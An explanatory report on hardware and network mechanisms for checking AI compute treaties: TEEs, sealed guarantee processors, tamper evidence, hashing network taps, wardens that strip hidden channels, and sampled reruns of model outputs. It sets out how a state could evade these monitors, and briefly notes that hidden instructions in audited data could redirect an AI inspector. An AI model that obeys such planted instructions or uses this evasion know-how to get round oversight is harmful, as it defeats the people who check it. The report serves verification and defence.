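Phones use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to protect fingerprint checks and secret keys, and cloud companies offer them to customers as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. But most available TEEs are in ordinary processors, and according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), training a large model entirely inside one is often impractical. For older AI chips, the paper proposes keeping the model and the checking program in a protected ordinary processor, sending the heavy arithmetic to unprotected AI chips, and recalculating a random part of their results.

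Nvidia has added similar protection to its AI chips. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed it in April 2025, it was an early release that covered a single server, whereas frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would protect work spread over several chips. Cloud services have been slow to offer customers such features. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock let customers run models inside a TEE through their standard interfaces.

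Current chips also have counters. Nvidia's H100 counts operations, memory accesses and data transfers, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). But engineers use these counters to find faults and speed up programs, and the chip's user can reset them. Ansari lists trustworthy on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and development.

One design for a new chip would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across it, each of which would stop an essential part of the chip from working without a valid licence. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. To run the chip without a licence, an owner would have to defeat thousands of blocks, but the blocks would have no protective casing.

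Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding verification functions:

| Approach | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs that use existing TEEs | Can document permitted work but can't prevent other work |
| Firmware | New control code for processors already on the chip | Needs the manufacturer's help, and outsiders can't easily check it |
| Retrofitted hardware | An added processor or a replacement network card | Easier to disconnect from the AI chip |
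| Integrated hardware | New circuits in the AI chip or on its board | Takes years to design and spread |

They estimate that integrated hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. This includes 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to fall out of use. If manufacturers started now, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

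### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

The most developed proposal for new hardware is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. They propose enclosing each AI chip and its memory in a sealed casing with a much simpler "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world.

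Because all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor, it can check what the AI chip is doing without trusting the chip. It can sign claims about the work, encrypt whatever leaves the casing, and combine its results with those of other guarantee processors. Its design would be open for anyone to examine. A manufacturer could hardly publish the design of a whole AI chip, because that would reveal its trade secrets.

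The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by pausing a large training run until the model has gone through an agreed test. The parties would decide who can change the rules, and the processor would accept an update only if enough of them had signed it. It could also require an update every three months or so and block the chip if none arrived. The states could instead use the device only to verify claims.

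If someone tries to open the casing, sensors make the device delete its keys, so it can no longer sign reports. The parties could also choose to have the AI chip permanently disabled. Petrie and Aarne regard this as necessary for promises about future use, because State A could otherwise openly remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

The practical obstacles are considerable. A single AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and the casing has to let that heat out without creating a way in. A casing around a whole rack would be easier to build, but technicians couldn't open it to replace a broken chip, so the owner might have to install spares and leave the broken chips inside. Encrypting all traffic on the fast links between chips would use computing power equal to about 3 per cent of an H100's.

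An early version could avoid some of this by using the network card, which already handles the data passing between servers. Amazon uses such cards to keep its cloud customers' machines separate. Petrie and Aarne consider a modified card a promising retrofit, though large cloud companies would have to replace their own network equipment at some cost.

Even a perfect guarantee processor couldn't detect every forbidden use. If a model searches a program for security holes, the computation may look the same whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues therefore limit their claims to rules that correspond to a technical difference in the computation.

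### Questions from the expert workshop

O'Gara and colleagues based their paper on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They found that many of the necessary parts exist, but that such security hardware is usually designed to protect a user's secrets from outsiders. In a verification scheme, the user may be the attacker, so the parts would need new tests before anyone relied on them.

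Much of the research on tampering also concerns smart cards and other small devices, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts and consist of several pieces of silicon joined together. Nobody has thoroughly tested the existing protections on AI chips. It's also unclear how a group of linked chips could accept a replacement for a broken one without giving State A a way to add extra chips.

False alarms are another problem. If each chip's casing wrongly detected tampering once every 100 years, a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about five false alarms a day. Wiping the chip's keys each time would interrupt the work, and automatically destroying the chip would be very expensive.

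Developers often split a model into stages that run on different chips, and only some of those chips receive the training data directly. A truthful report from one of the other chips would reveal little about whether the data was permitted. A few compromised chips could also pass gradients between two supposedly separate groups, which would undermine a limit on cluster size even if every other chip worked correctly.

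O'Gara and colleagues ask how much of the chip the monitoring device needs to access. Access to the chip's memory would help identify the work but also create more opportunities for leaks and attacks. They suggest that a small module for signatures and a secure meter might be enough for some agreements, without a full TEE.

### Who made it, and who can open it

All of these designs depend on the honesty of the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and whoever holds the keys used to authenticate it. If one of them secretly helps State A, a false report could carry a valid signature. For example, if China wanted to verify American data centres that use Nvidia chips, it would have to trust an American company that the American government might be able to influence. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, MIRI's Naci Cankaya considers it unlikely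 that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist even their own governments.

The owner's access to the hardware is just as serious a problem. Confidential computing protects cloud customers from the software on a company's machines, but they still have to trust the company to guard the hardware, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Under a treaty, State A would guard the chips while also being the party suspected of cheating, and it would have access to them for years. Researchers have already broken commercial TEEs through physical access. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia didn't claim in April 2025 that its TEE could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

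Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, though they can't say what this would cost per device. For verification, they would accept tamper evidence, which lets an inspector see afterwards that someone has interfered. Ansari also favours this standard and compares it to nuclear inspections. Tamper evidence should be enough against a covert adversary.

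Seals and round-the-clock cameras are the simplest forms of tamper evidence. A more elaborate form derives the device's secret key from its casing. Tiny manufacturing irregularities make every casing electrically unique, and the device calculates the key by measuring them. Opening the casing changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key, even if the power was off when someone opened the casing.

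The value of random inspections depends on how many chips State A needs to alter. Training a large model in secret would take many altered chips, so a sample would probably include some. But Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that copying a finished model out of the protected hardware might take only one. If State A alters one chip out of 10,000 and inspectors examine 300, they have a 3 per cent chance of picking it.

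A change made at the factory wouldn't break any seal. Aarne and Petrie would therefore place observers from each bloc in the factories, send chips to randomly chosen testing centres, and assign finished devices to customers at random. Inspectors would also examine one in every 1,000 devices in detail. The chance that a batch with *n* altered devices has at least one in the sample is

*1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>*

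This gives 10 per cent for 100 altered devices, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000. But picking an altered device helps only if the inspectors can recognise the alteration.

### Can rivals build hardware that both trust?

Cankaya doubts that two rival states could recognise a trustworthy chip, and recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors or AI chips meant to be trusted by both. His strongest argument is that an inspector would have to prove that a chip has not been maliciously changed. Researchers have demonstrated a malicious change that adds no circuits, leaves the layout intact, and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Three decades of work on electronics for nuclear inspections have produced mutual trust only in extremely simple devices.

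Even a flawless guarantee processor could still receive false data, because the data would pass through other complex chips, such as those that convert light from a cable into bits. Cankaya therefore distrusts any chip that the relying side didn't make domestically, even after inspection. He also wants a system that engineers could install within weeks or months of an agreement, which rules out waiting for new chips.

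FlexHEG expresses confidence that some version of its design is feasible. Its best argument is that State B needs only enough independent obstacles to make an attack very likely to fail, not proof that every chip is clean. An attacker would have to alter the production equipment while observers watched, get the altered chips past randomly assigned testing centres, and avoid detection in the final sampling. The guarantee processor is also much simpler than an AI chip, so experts from both sides could review its design and demand a reason for every choice.

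If suspicion remained, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, so that neither had to trust the other's. Both processors would receive the same data, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Both blocs would still need to trust the casing around the part that compares the outputs. Putting one bloc's casing inside the other's might make that possible.

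This version is close to Cankaya's alternative, in which each side relies on its own equipment and the two sets check each other. He would keep the equipment in separate, guarded boxes connected by optical parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether a sealed casing could replace the guards. Cankaya has the stronger case for now, since Aarne and Petrie themselves say that physical protection is a less established science than cryptography and may need a new joint design.

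The timetable also favours his approach for any agreement in the next few years. FlexHEG aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that integrated hardware could not displace older chips before 2030 even if work began today. Retrofitted versions could come sooner. Harack and colleagues propose combining narrow-purpose verification devices in ordinary data centres with one data centre that both sides have verified and can use for confidential calculations. The most difficult programmable hardware would then be in one closely watched place instead of beside every chip.

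### Where a chip's own report may be enough

Petrie and Aarne think that software using existing TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a government can fall back on its courts and a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to break its own chips. Where cloud companies are willing to cooperate, Ansari would start with the counters in today's chips.

Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's method, keys in the hardware sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data added later. A regulator could compare the signed records with the developer's account of the training run. In the simplest version, the developer has to show the regulator its detailed logs, which may be acceptable within one country but would not be acceptable between rival countries.

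Attestation can also help people who have no access to a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies it to research funding decisions, where the funder wants to keep its model private but outsiders want to be sure that the approved system assessed the applications.

Rival states could still use such reports as additional evidence. To hide a training run, State A would have to make the chip's report agree with the power readings and the recorded network traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest using TEE-based reports in this way while engineers develop hardware that both sides trust more.

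### Who could switch the chips off?

In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip for telecommunications equipment. It contained a back door that let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority. Critics objected to its threat to privacy and its technical weaknesses, and the chip was never widely used. O'Gara and colleagues expect similar resistance to monitoring AI chips. They warn that a government could use the information for surveillance, and that hackers could attack the monitoring agency to gain the same powers.

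IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues instead that verification in hardware would spare governments a choice between ignoring misuse and watching everyone closely. This is plausible for a device that releases only a few agreed statements with the owner's knowledge, but less convincing for one that can also stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie concede that if one bloc supplied another's guarantee processors, it might be able to use deliberate flaws to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

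Requiring several states to approve every rule would make it harder for one of them to abuse the system. But if chips stop working without regular updates, a state that refuses to sign might be able to shut down everyone's data centres. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards include extending the old rules during a disagreement and falling back on a baseline set of rules. A device that only verifies claims avoids this danger, though State A could still break its promise and accept the consequences.

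The Chip Security Act would create a more one-sided arrangement. The US Commerce Department would choose the mechanism for exported chips, and foreign owners would have no vote on it. According to the text that Rehman quotes, the mechanism could be built into the chips' software, firmware or hardware.

A state with its own chip factories could also escape outside control by starting to make chips without guarantee processors and gradually leaving the agreement, which worries verifiers more than owners. Petrie and colleagues therefore accept that even rules built into the hardware couldn't bind such a state permanently.

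## How can network traffic be recorded without being revealed?

State B can record the traffic on the cables around State A's chips instead of relying on the chips' own reports. A hidden job needs instructions from outside and is useless to State A unless its results get out. If all the outgoing traffic follows from the incoming traffic and the declared models, it can contain little output from undeclared work.

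A recording of the traffic would contain much of what State A wants to protect, including its customers' prompts. Recent designs therefore separate recording the traffic from checking it. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without disturbing it, turns the copy into hashes, and sends State B only the hashes. State A keeps the readable data. State B can later pick hashes at random, and State A must produce the matching data for a sealed checking facility.

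In 2025, Harack and colleagues proposed "digital perimeters" of this kind, in which the parties commit to all of a cluster's traffic. Baker and colleagues described taps that sit closer to the chips and log random samples of the data entering and leaving each chip or server. They thought tapping a chip's connections to its memory or nearest neighbours would be very difficult, while taps further out are easier to install but miss more. Both methods leave a record of the traffic's content, whereas speed limits on racks only restrict how much data can pass.

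Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. The German exchange in Frankfurt installed 60 devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic, because traders may try to hide what they did and regulators want a complete record. An exchange can trust its own devices, but State A and State B would each suspect the other's.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a model in State A's data centre to summarise a contract. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows a request like this through the whole design. The recording part works roughly as follows:

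1. The request arrives encrypted. A gateway decrypts it and passes it through the tap to the chips.
2. The tap receives the request in a stream of bytes that also contains other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. It doesn't try to tell them apart.
3. The chips write the summary, and its tokens pass back through the tap.
4. The tap divides the traffic into blocks and hashes each one. It leaves out the addressing information on each packet of data, because data centres rarely keep this and a single missing byte would change the hash.
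5. The hashes go to both states, which store them and note when they arrived. The tap doesn't add the time itself, since it could hide a message in the last digits.
6. State A stores the request and the answer, along with a manifest that lists which hashes cover which data.

State B now has a long list of hashes and arrival times. It can tell roughly how much traffic there was, but not what anyone wrote.

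Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each containing one token. The summary is 120 tokens long, and the next customer's answer is 70. The first hash then covers the whole summary and the first 30 tokens of the other answer, and the next hash covers the remaining 40. If State B challenges the first hash, State A finds it in the manifest and sends both prompts and the 150 tokens to the checking facility. State A fails the challenge if it can't produce data that gives this hash. If the data matches, the facility still has to check whether the declared model wrote those tokens, usually by rerunning the work.

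The two sides have to agree on the size of the blocks. A single hash for a month of traffic would leave State B very little to store, but checking it would mean rerunning the whole month of work. If the blocks are very small, State B can guess their contents. Each token comes from a vocabulary of about 200,000, so if every token had its own hash, State B could hash the entire vocabulary and use the matches to recover each answer token by token.

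Hashing longer blocks of text soon makes it impractical to recover the text by guessing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers an attacker with a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly come next at each point, the chip could work out any text of fewer than seven tokens within a month. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or covering about 100 packets with each hash.

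Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic. The tap can then hash the encrypted data, as long as State A keeps the keys and provides them when State B challenges a hash. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes this the default, with a recording device that commits only to encrypted traffic. Hashing encrypted traffic wouldn't work if a trusted execution environment hid the keys even from State A, because nobody could decrypt the record later. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that most AI data centres don't encrypt the links between their chips, but that Nvidia is moving towards encrypting them.

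### Using equipment that only one side trusts

State B wants taps it can rely on, so State A has to let a rival's device read all its customers' data. State A can accept this only if it knows exactly what the device sends out.

Long network cables carry data as light in glass fibres. A passive splitter diverts part of this light into a second fibre, so two receivers get the same signal. A splitter on the tap's outgoing cable gives State A a copy of every bit that the tap sends to State B. State A also has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself, compare them with the tap's output, and detect even one extra byte.

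A malicious tap could still send the correct hashes in a way that carries a hidden message, for example by delaying some of them slightly or changing the wavelength of the light. State A therefore uses its own equipment inside the building to turn the tap's light into an electrical signal and send the same bits out with a new laser, in batches or at random times. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing.

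But now State A's equipment could change the hashes. A splitter after the new laser therefore returns a copy to State B's tap, which compares it with what it originally sent. The full path is:

*State B's tap → splitter (copy to State A) → State A's new laser → splitter (copy to the tap) → State B*

State B also has to send the checking equipment inside the building a list of the hashes it wants to check. A one-way link prevents the equipment from replying over the same cable. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. An optical isolator between them blocks light that travels backwards, and State A uses splitters to confirm that none does.

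In this arrangement, both sides need to trust only the optical parts. The simplest type of splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that light passes from one to the other. It has no circuits, memory or software, so it can't follow a hidden instruction. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, or remove it at short notice and take it apart in a laboratory. They have no comparable way to rule out hidden changes in an advanced chip. Cankaya calls the approach "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*.

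Comparing signals shows that something is wrong, but not who caused it. If the two sets of hashes differ, each state can blame the other's equipment, whether State A's laser or State B's tap. A device could also cause an error on purpose to send the other side one bit of information. The two states would have to agree in advance how many errors to tolerate before investigating. They would also need an alarm that neither could silence or set off falsely, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem.

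### Removing hidden messages from ordinary traffic

These precautions keep State B from stealing data, but State A might also smuggle out the results of secret work by hiding them in its answers to customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya and four colleagues, April 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" intended to prevent this. It sits between the data centre and the outside world, and combines a tap with an active warden, a device that rewrites the parts of the traffic where a message could be hidden.

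Port numbers are one such hiding place. A computer that opens a connection labels it with a port number, which it can choose almost freely. If it uses 5000 to mean 0 and 5001 to mean 1, each connection carries one hidden bit. A thousand connections a second would carry more than 10 megabytes a day, and the message contents would look normal. The warden replaces each port number with a random one and stores the original so replies still reach the right place.

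If either state chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two states generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each state picks a number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes have been exchanged, the states reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. The result is random if at least one state chose its number randomly. The states prepare these numbers in bulk so that traffic doesn't have to wait, and use splitters to check that the warden takes them in the right order.

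The warden also holds packets back briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With releases every 10 milliseconds, State A could still send up to 19 hidden bits per release by varying the number of packets, and many more by varying their order. The paper therefore proposes releasing a fixed number of packets for each connection, in a fixed order. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce a token.

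### What the design has shown so far

Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and his colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical 100-gigabit link at the edge of a data centre is about 2,600 times as fast.

The case for the higher speed rests on existing devices. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to work as an active warden, and it handled 100 gigabits per second. Commercial taps with reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) are faster still. But each of these devices has a single owner who trusts it, so none of them tests the arrangement of splitters and cross-checks. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller amount for parts.

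Storage appears affordable. The paper assumes a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second, each with about 200 bytes of formatting. In a year, State A would have to store about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. If every packet had its own hash, State B would have to store 200 petabytes of hashes. One hash for every 100 packets would reduce this to 2 petabytes and prevent the guessing attack.

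The more serious limitation is that the warden can't remove every hidden message. The table shows two ways hidden messages could still leave a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity. It uses the earlier examples of a trillion-parameter model and a 20-kilobit research idea.

| Hidden channel | Highest estimated rate | Time to send the idea | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in answers | 40 megabits per second | 0.5 milliseconds | 2.3 days |
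| Faked hardware failures | 1,250 bits per day | 16 days | 18 million years |

The first channel exists because running the same model twice can give slightly different results, so the checker has to accept some deviations. State A could use its choice among the acceptable tokens to send a message. The paper estimates that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token even if the checker reruns the work, or about 40 million bits a second for a cluster that produces 400 million tokens a second. This is a worst case, because it assumes that State A controls every answer, but it still means that the gateway does little to stop the theft of results until the checker can reproduce answers exactly.

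In the second channel, State A sends a message by cutting off an answer and blaming a broken chip. Choosing one of 8,000 places to stop conveys 13 bits, and a cluster of this size would normally have about 96 failures a day. State B could look for unusual failure rates, or have the warden add fake failures to obscure the message.

The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in, because a prompt can contain almost anything. State A could therefore start a secret job from outside. If the job only had to report whether an experiment had worked, its result would be a single bit, and no gateway could reliably block that. The paper leaves these cases to other checks, such as comparing the declared work with the work the chips had time to do.

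### Why inference is easier to record than training

Cankaya considers a small group of chips that serves customers, a pod of 256 Nvidia chips, which is large enough to run a model such as DeepSeek-R1. All the fast communication between the chips stays inside the pod, and only prompts, answers, files and administrators' commands cross its boundary. At full speed, the pod produces about 385,000 tokens a second. With 250 bytes of formatting for each token, this comes to 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 gigabits per second, which an ordinary network card could handle.

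A data centre with 200,000 chips would have nearly 800 of these pods, with a combined traffic of about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya had no data on what else crosses the edge of a real data centre, so he multiplied the figure by 100 to be safe. With that margin, the parts for the taps would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The hundredfold margin is a guess, and the cost estimate doesn't include guards or sealing the building.

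Training uses many pods at once, and they constantly exchange gradients. If State B drew the perimeter around the entire cluster, the taps would miss these exchanges. To record them, it would have to tap the links between pods. One pod's links to the others can carry about 205 terabits per second, which is some 270,000 times its traffic with customers and too much for anyone to store in full.

| Where the taps are | What they record | Estimated cost as a share of the data centre |
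|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers, commands and files | About 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Models loaded, training data read, versions of a model saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

Random sampling could make the last row manageable. State B would put a splitter on every link between pods and run the fibres to an optical switch, which connects one of them at a time to a recorder. State A couldn't predict which link would be recorded next. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits per second for each pod, and the equipment would cost around $25,000, compared with $12 million for the pod itself. As with random checks of chips, a few hundred independent samples would probably include some hidden training even if it made up only 1 per cent of the traffic.

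A sample of this kind can reveal a lot, because a gradient depends on every example in the batch and is practically unique to one training step. But the sample alone is just a long list of numbers, so State A would have to label each transfer with the job, training step and part of the model it belongs to. A checker could then recalculate that step and compare the result. State A couldn't keep all the traffic between pods, so the taps might have to store the samples themselves. State B's equipment would then contain pieces of readable data and would have to stay in the building under guard.

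Sampling also faces physical obstacles. A splitter takes 5 to 10 per cent of the light, and many fast links have little to spare. Even a small loss would make more of these links fail, and a brief failure can interrupt a training run. Many connections inside racks use copper cables, which a glass splitter can't tap. Copying their signals would require new electronics and the manufacturers' cooperation, and Cankaya expects this to take at least a year of preparation before production could start.

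The groups of chips with such internal connections are growing. A pod of Google's AI chips can contain more than 9,000, so an entire frontier training run could happen without any data crossing a link between pods. State B would then depend on the taps at the edge and on the storage links, where it could at least see State A loading an undeclared model or saving a new one.

The optical switches used for sampling are also scarce. At one per pod, 100 million chips would need about 390,000 switches, but manufacturers made only about 10,000 in 2023. The taps for customer traffic don't need these switches, which is one reason to begin with inference. Amodo is building a pilot with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and also has projects on packet hashing and tap design.

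### Traffic that goes around the taps

MIRI points out that taps work only if they intercept all or nearly all communication with the chips. State A could try to bypass them with a hidden cable or radio, or by sending signals through the power supply. State B would have to stop a building's owner from communicating with their own machines, which is like guarding against an insider who controls the site.

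The proposed defences are mostly physical. Guards and cameras would record who enters and which devices they touch, and inspectors would check the cabling at random. Shielding, filters on the power lines and deliberate radio noise would weaken any signals that cables don't carry. State B could also install sensors that detect unusual radio signals or sound and send it only an alarm.

Shielded rooms for government secrets already exist, but they are designed to let almost nothing out, and workers assemble and test some of their parts by hand. A treaty would need cheaper protection that factories could produce quickly for very large buildings. It could tolerate some leakage, but nobody has worked out how much useful secret work State A could do if leakage were limited to the few kilobits per second that MIRI considers achievable.

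State A could practise its attacks on a copy of the equipment, but to stay hidden it would have to get past every layer of protection each time it attacked the real equipment. Disconnecting a tap wouldn't work, because State B would notice that the hashes had stopped. The taps could also sign a running summary of everything they had sent, so that State B would notice if individual hashes were lost on the way.

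The checking facility needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. State B's computers would handle readable weights and customer data there, so even a leak of a few bits could matter. However, the facility might need only three racks, which are far easier to guard than a building with 200,000 chips.

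## How much recorded work must be run again to catch cheating?

A hash on State B's list proves that State A hasn't changed a record since it passed the tap, but not that the declared model produced the answer in that record. To check that, someone has to run the work again and compare the results, which is called recomputation. Repeating everything would take as many chips as the original work, so State B picks a random sample of hashes. The sample can be very small, but it is harder to make sure that each rerun gives a clear result.

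### Inside the audit room

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* places the reruns in a sealed room inside State A's data centre. An audit has six steps:

1. State B picks hashes at random and sends them into the room over a one-way link.
2. State A supplies the data behind those hashes, the matching part of its manifest, and the hardware and software details needed to repeat the work.
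3. Three small groups of computers receive identical copies. State A trusts one group, State B trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each group hashes the data and checks that it matches the hashes from the tap.
4. Each group runs the work again and compares the result with the record.
5. Each group checks whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
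6. The groups compare their verdicts. A result leaves the room only if all of them agree, and both states receive a copy.

If nothing is wrong, the result can contain only the hashes State B asked about. If the groups find a violation, the result can identify the suspicious records by their hashes without revealing their contents. The three groups should have different suppliers, hardware and software, so that a single hidden flaw can't corrupt all of them.

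Step 5 is simple when the rule concerns a list of approved models, but a ban on certain uses requires judgement. Hausenloy and Li have built a prototype inspector from Anthropic's model Claude. The inspector reads data such as power and memory use and gives a verdict with reasons. An inspector of this kind could also read prompts and answers in the audit room. State A might then hide instructions to the inspector in the data, so the inspector would have to resist them.

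Rerunning large models takes powerful AI chips, which State B can't fully trust even if it bought them itself. Each group therefore has a small, simple computer that controls the audit and a powerful machine that does the calculation. The controller gives the powerful machine the inputs and compares its result with the answer State A recorded. It withholds that answer from the machine because a sabotaged machine could otherwise send it back without doing the calculation, and a false record would pass.

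### How many records to check

Suppose a share *p* of the records is false and State B checks *n* of them at random. The chance that a single check lands on an honest record is 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

*1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

If one record in 1,000 is false and State B checks 3,000, the chance that it picks only honest ones is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or 5 per cent. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of catching State A.

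State B doesn't know *p* but can use the same formula to set an upper limit on it. If the false share were 3 ÷ *n*, all *n* checks would find nothing false only about one time in twenty. An audit of 3,000 records that finds none false therefore rules out a false share above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The table, based on figures in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, shows other sample sizes.

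| Records checked | Largest false share consistent with a clean audit (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a false share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula. If 1,000 out of a million records are false, each check has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding one. If 17 million out of 17 billion are false, the chance is the same, and so is the number of checks State B needs. (The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it, and then it works in State B's favour.)

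Reruns therefore take little compute. If 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, checking 3,000 of those requests means rerunning one in nearly six million. A single chip could do this in less than an hour if the requests are of similar size.

But the same share of a larger fleet allows more cheating. With 200,000 chips, 0.1 per cent is the work of 200 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, these would take about 145 days to reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. With two million chips, 0.1 per cent is the work of 2,000. To keep the hidden work below that of 200 chips, State B has to check 30,000 records instead of 3,000, which is still a tiny part of the total.

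The formula also treats all records as equal. State A could put a lot of forbidden work into a few enormous records and hope that State B doesn't pick them. To prevent this, the parties could limit the compute behind each record, or State B could sample records in proportion to their compute. State B could also check single forward passes (one run of the data through the model) instead of whole conversations, which would allow more checks with the same amount of compute.

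Checks must also detect false records reliably. If a check misses half of the false records it examines, State B needs twice as many checks for the same confidence. Sampling also can't reveal work that left no record, such as a job whose results are sent out through a hidden radio. Detecting such work depends on the taps and the physical defences around them.

### How much detection is enough?

State A is a covert adversary, so State B needs only to make cheating a bad bet. Cheating is deterred when

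*chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating*

Suppose a forbidden training run is worth 40 to State A, and the penalty for being caught is 100. A detection chance above 40 per cent is enough to deter it. If one record in 1,000 is false, State B needs about 510 checks to reach that chance. If the run were worth 90, the chance would have to exceed 90 per cent, and State B would need about 2,300 checks.

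A covert adversary also has to avoid detection every time, because State A loses as soon as one attempt is discovered. An attacker that doesn't mind discovery can keep trying methods until one works. Suppose State B checks 3,000 records every day for a year, about 1.1 million in total. To have an even chance of going undetected all year, State A would have to falsify fewer than about one in 1.6 million records. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that fraction equals the work of about an eighth of one chip.

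Old records add to State A's risk of being caught cheating, because State B can sample last year's hashes again with better software as long as State A has to keep the data. To avoid detection, State A has to evade both today's checks and any that State B may develop later.

These figures for sampling assume that a false record always fails the check, that an honest one always passes, and that both sides accept the result. The behaviour of AI chips makes the first two assumptions hard to satisfy.

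### Why the same input can give different outputs

Chips round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1, 1,000 and −1,000. Adding 1 and 1,000 first gives 1,001, which the computer rounds to 1,000, so the total is 0. Adding 1,000 and −1,000 first gives a total of 1. AI chips keep more digits, but they add very long lists of numbers and divide each list among many small circuits working at the same time.

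The order often depends on how busy the data centre is. Chips process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the software may divide the sums differently when the batch is larger. In findings quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines identified changes in batch size as the main reason AI services give varying answers. The type of chip and the software version also matter.

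Most rounding differences have no visible effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. Each later token depends on those before it, so the rest of the answer may then be completely different. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, small differences near the start can even affect whether the final answer is correct. In one test, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

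If State B accepted answers that were roughly right, State A could hide messages in its choice of tokens, as with the gateway. It could also add an undeclared request to a batch or change its software to free up time for secret work, and blame the resulting differences on rounding.

### Making reruns match exactly

One remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Reported slowdowns vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines' first version and 34 per cent for LMSYS's own. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives a performance loss of about 20 per cent for Thinking Machines' method, while Thinking Machines has reported only 5 per cent for its own training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports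 minimal overhead for the software behind its V4 models.

This loss matters more than the computing needed for the reruns, because it affects all of State A's work and not just the sample. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, a 20 per cent loss is equivalent to switching off 40,000 of them. Even a 5 per cent loss is equivalent to switching off 10,000, while the daily audit needs only a fraction of one chip. DeepSeek's result is therefore encouraging, but State A's software may be harder to adapt.

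Cankaya argues that State A can keep its normal software and record the conditions instead. He ran two widely used inference programs, without modifying them, on several types of Nvidia chip. The results were identical to the last bit whenever he kept the following the same:

- the type of chip
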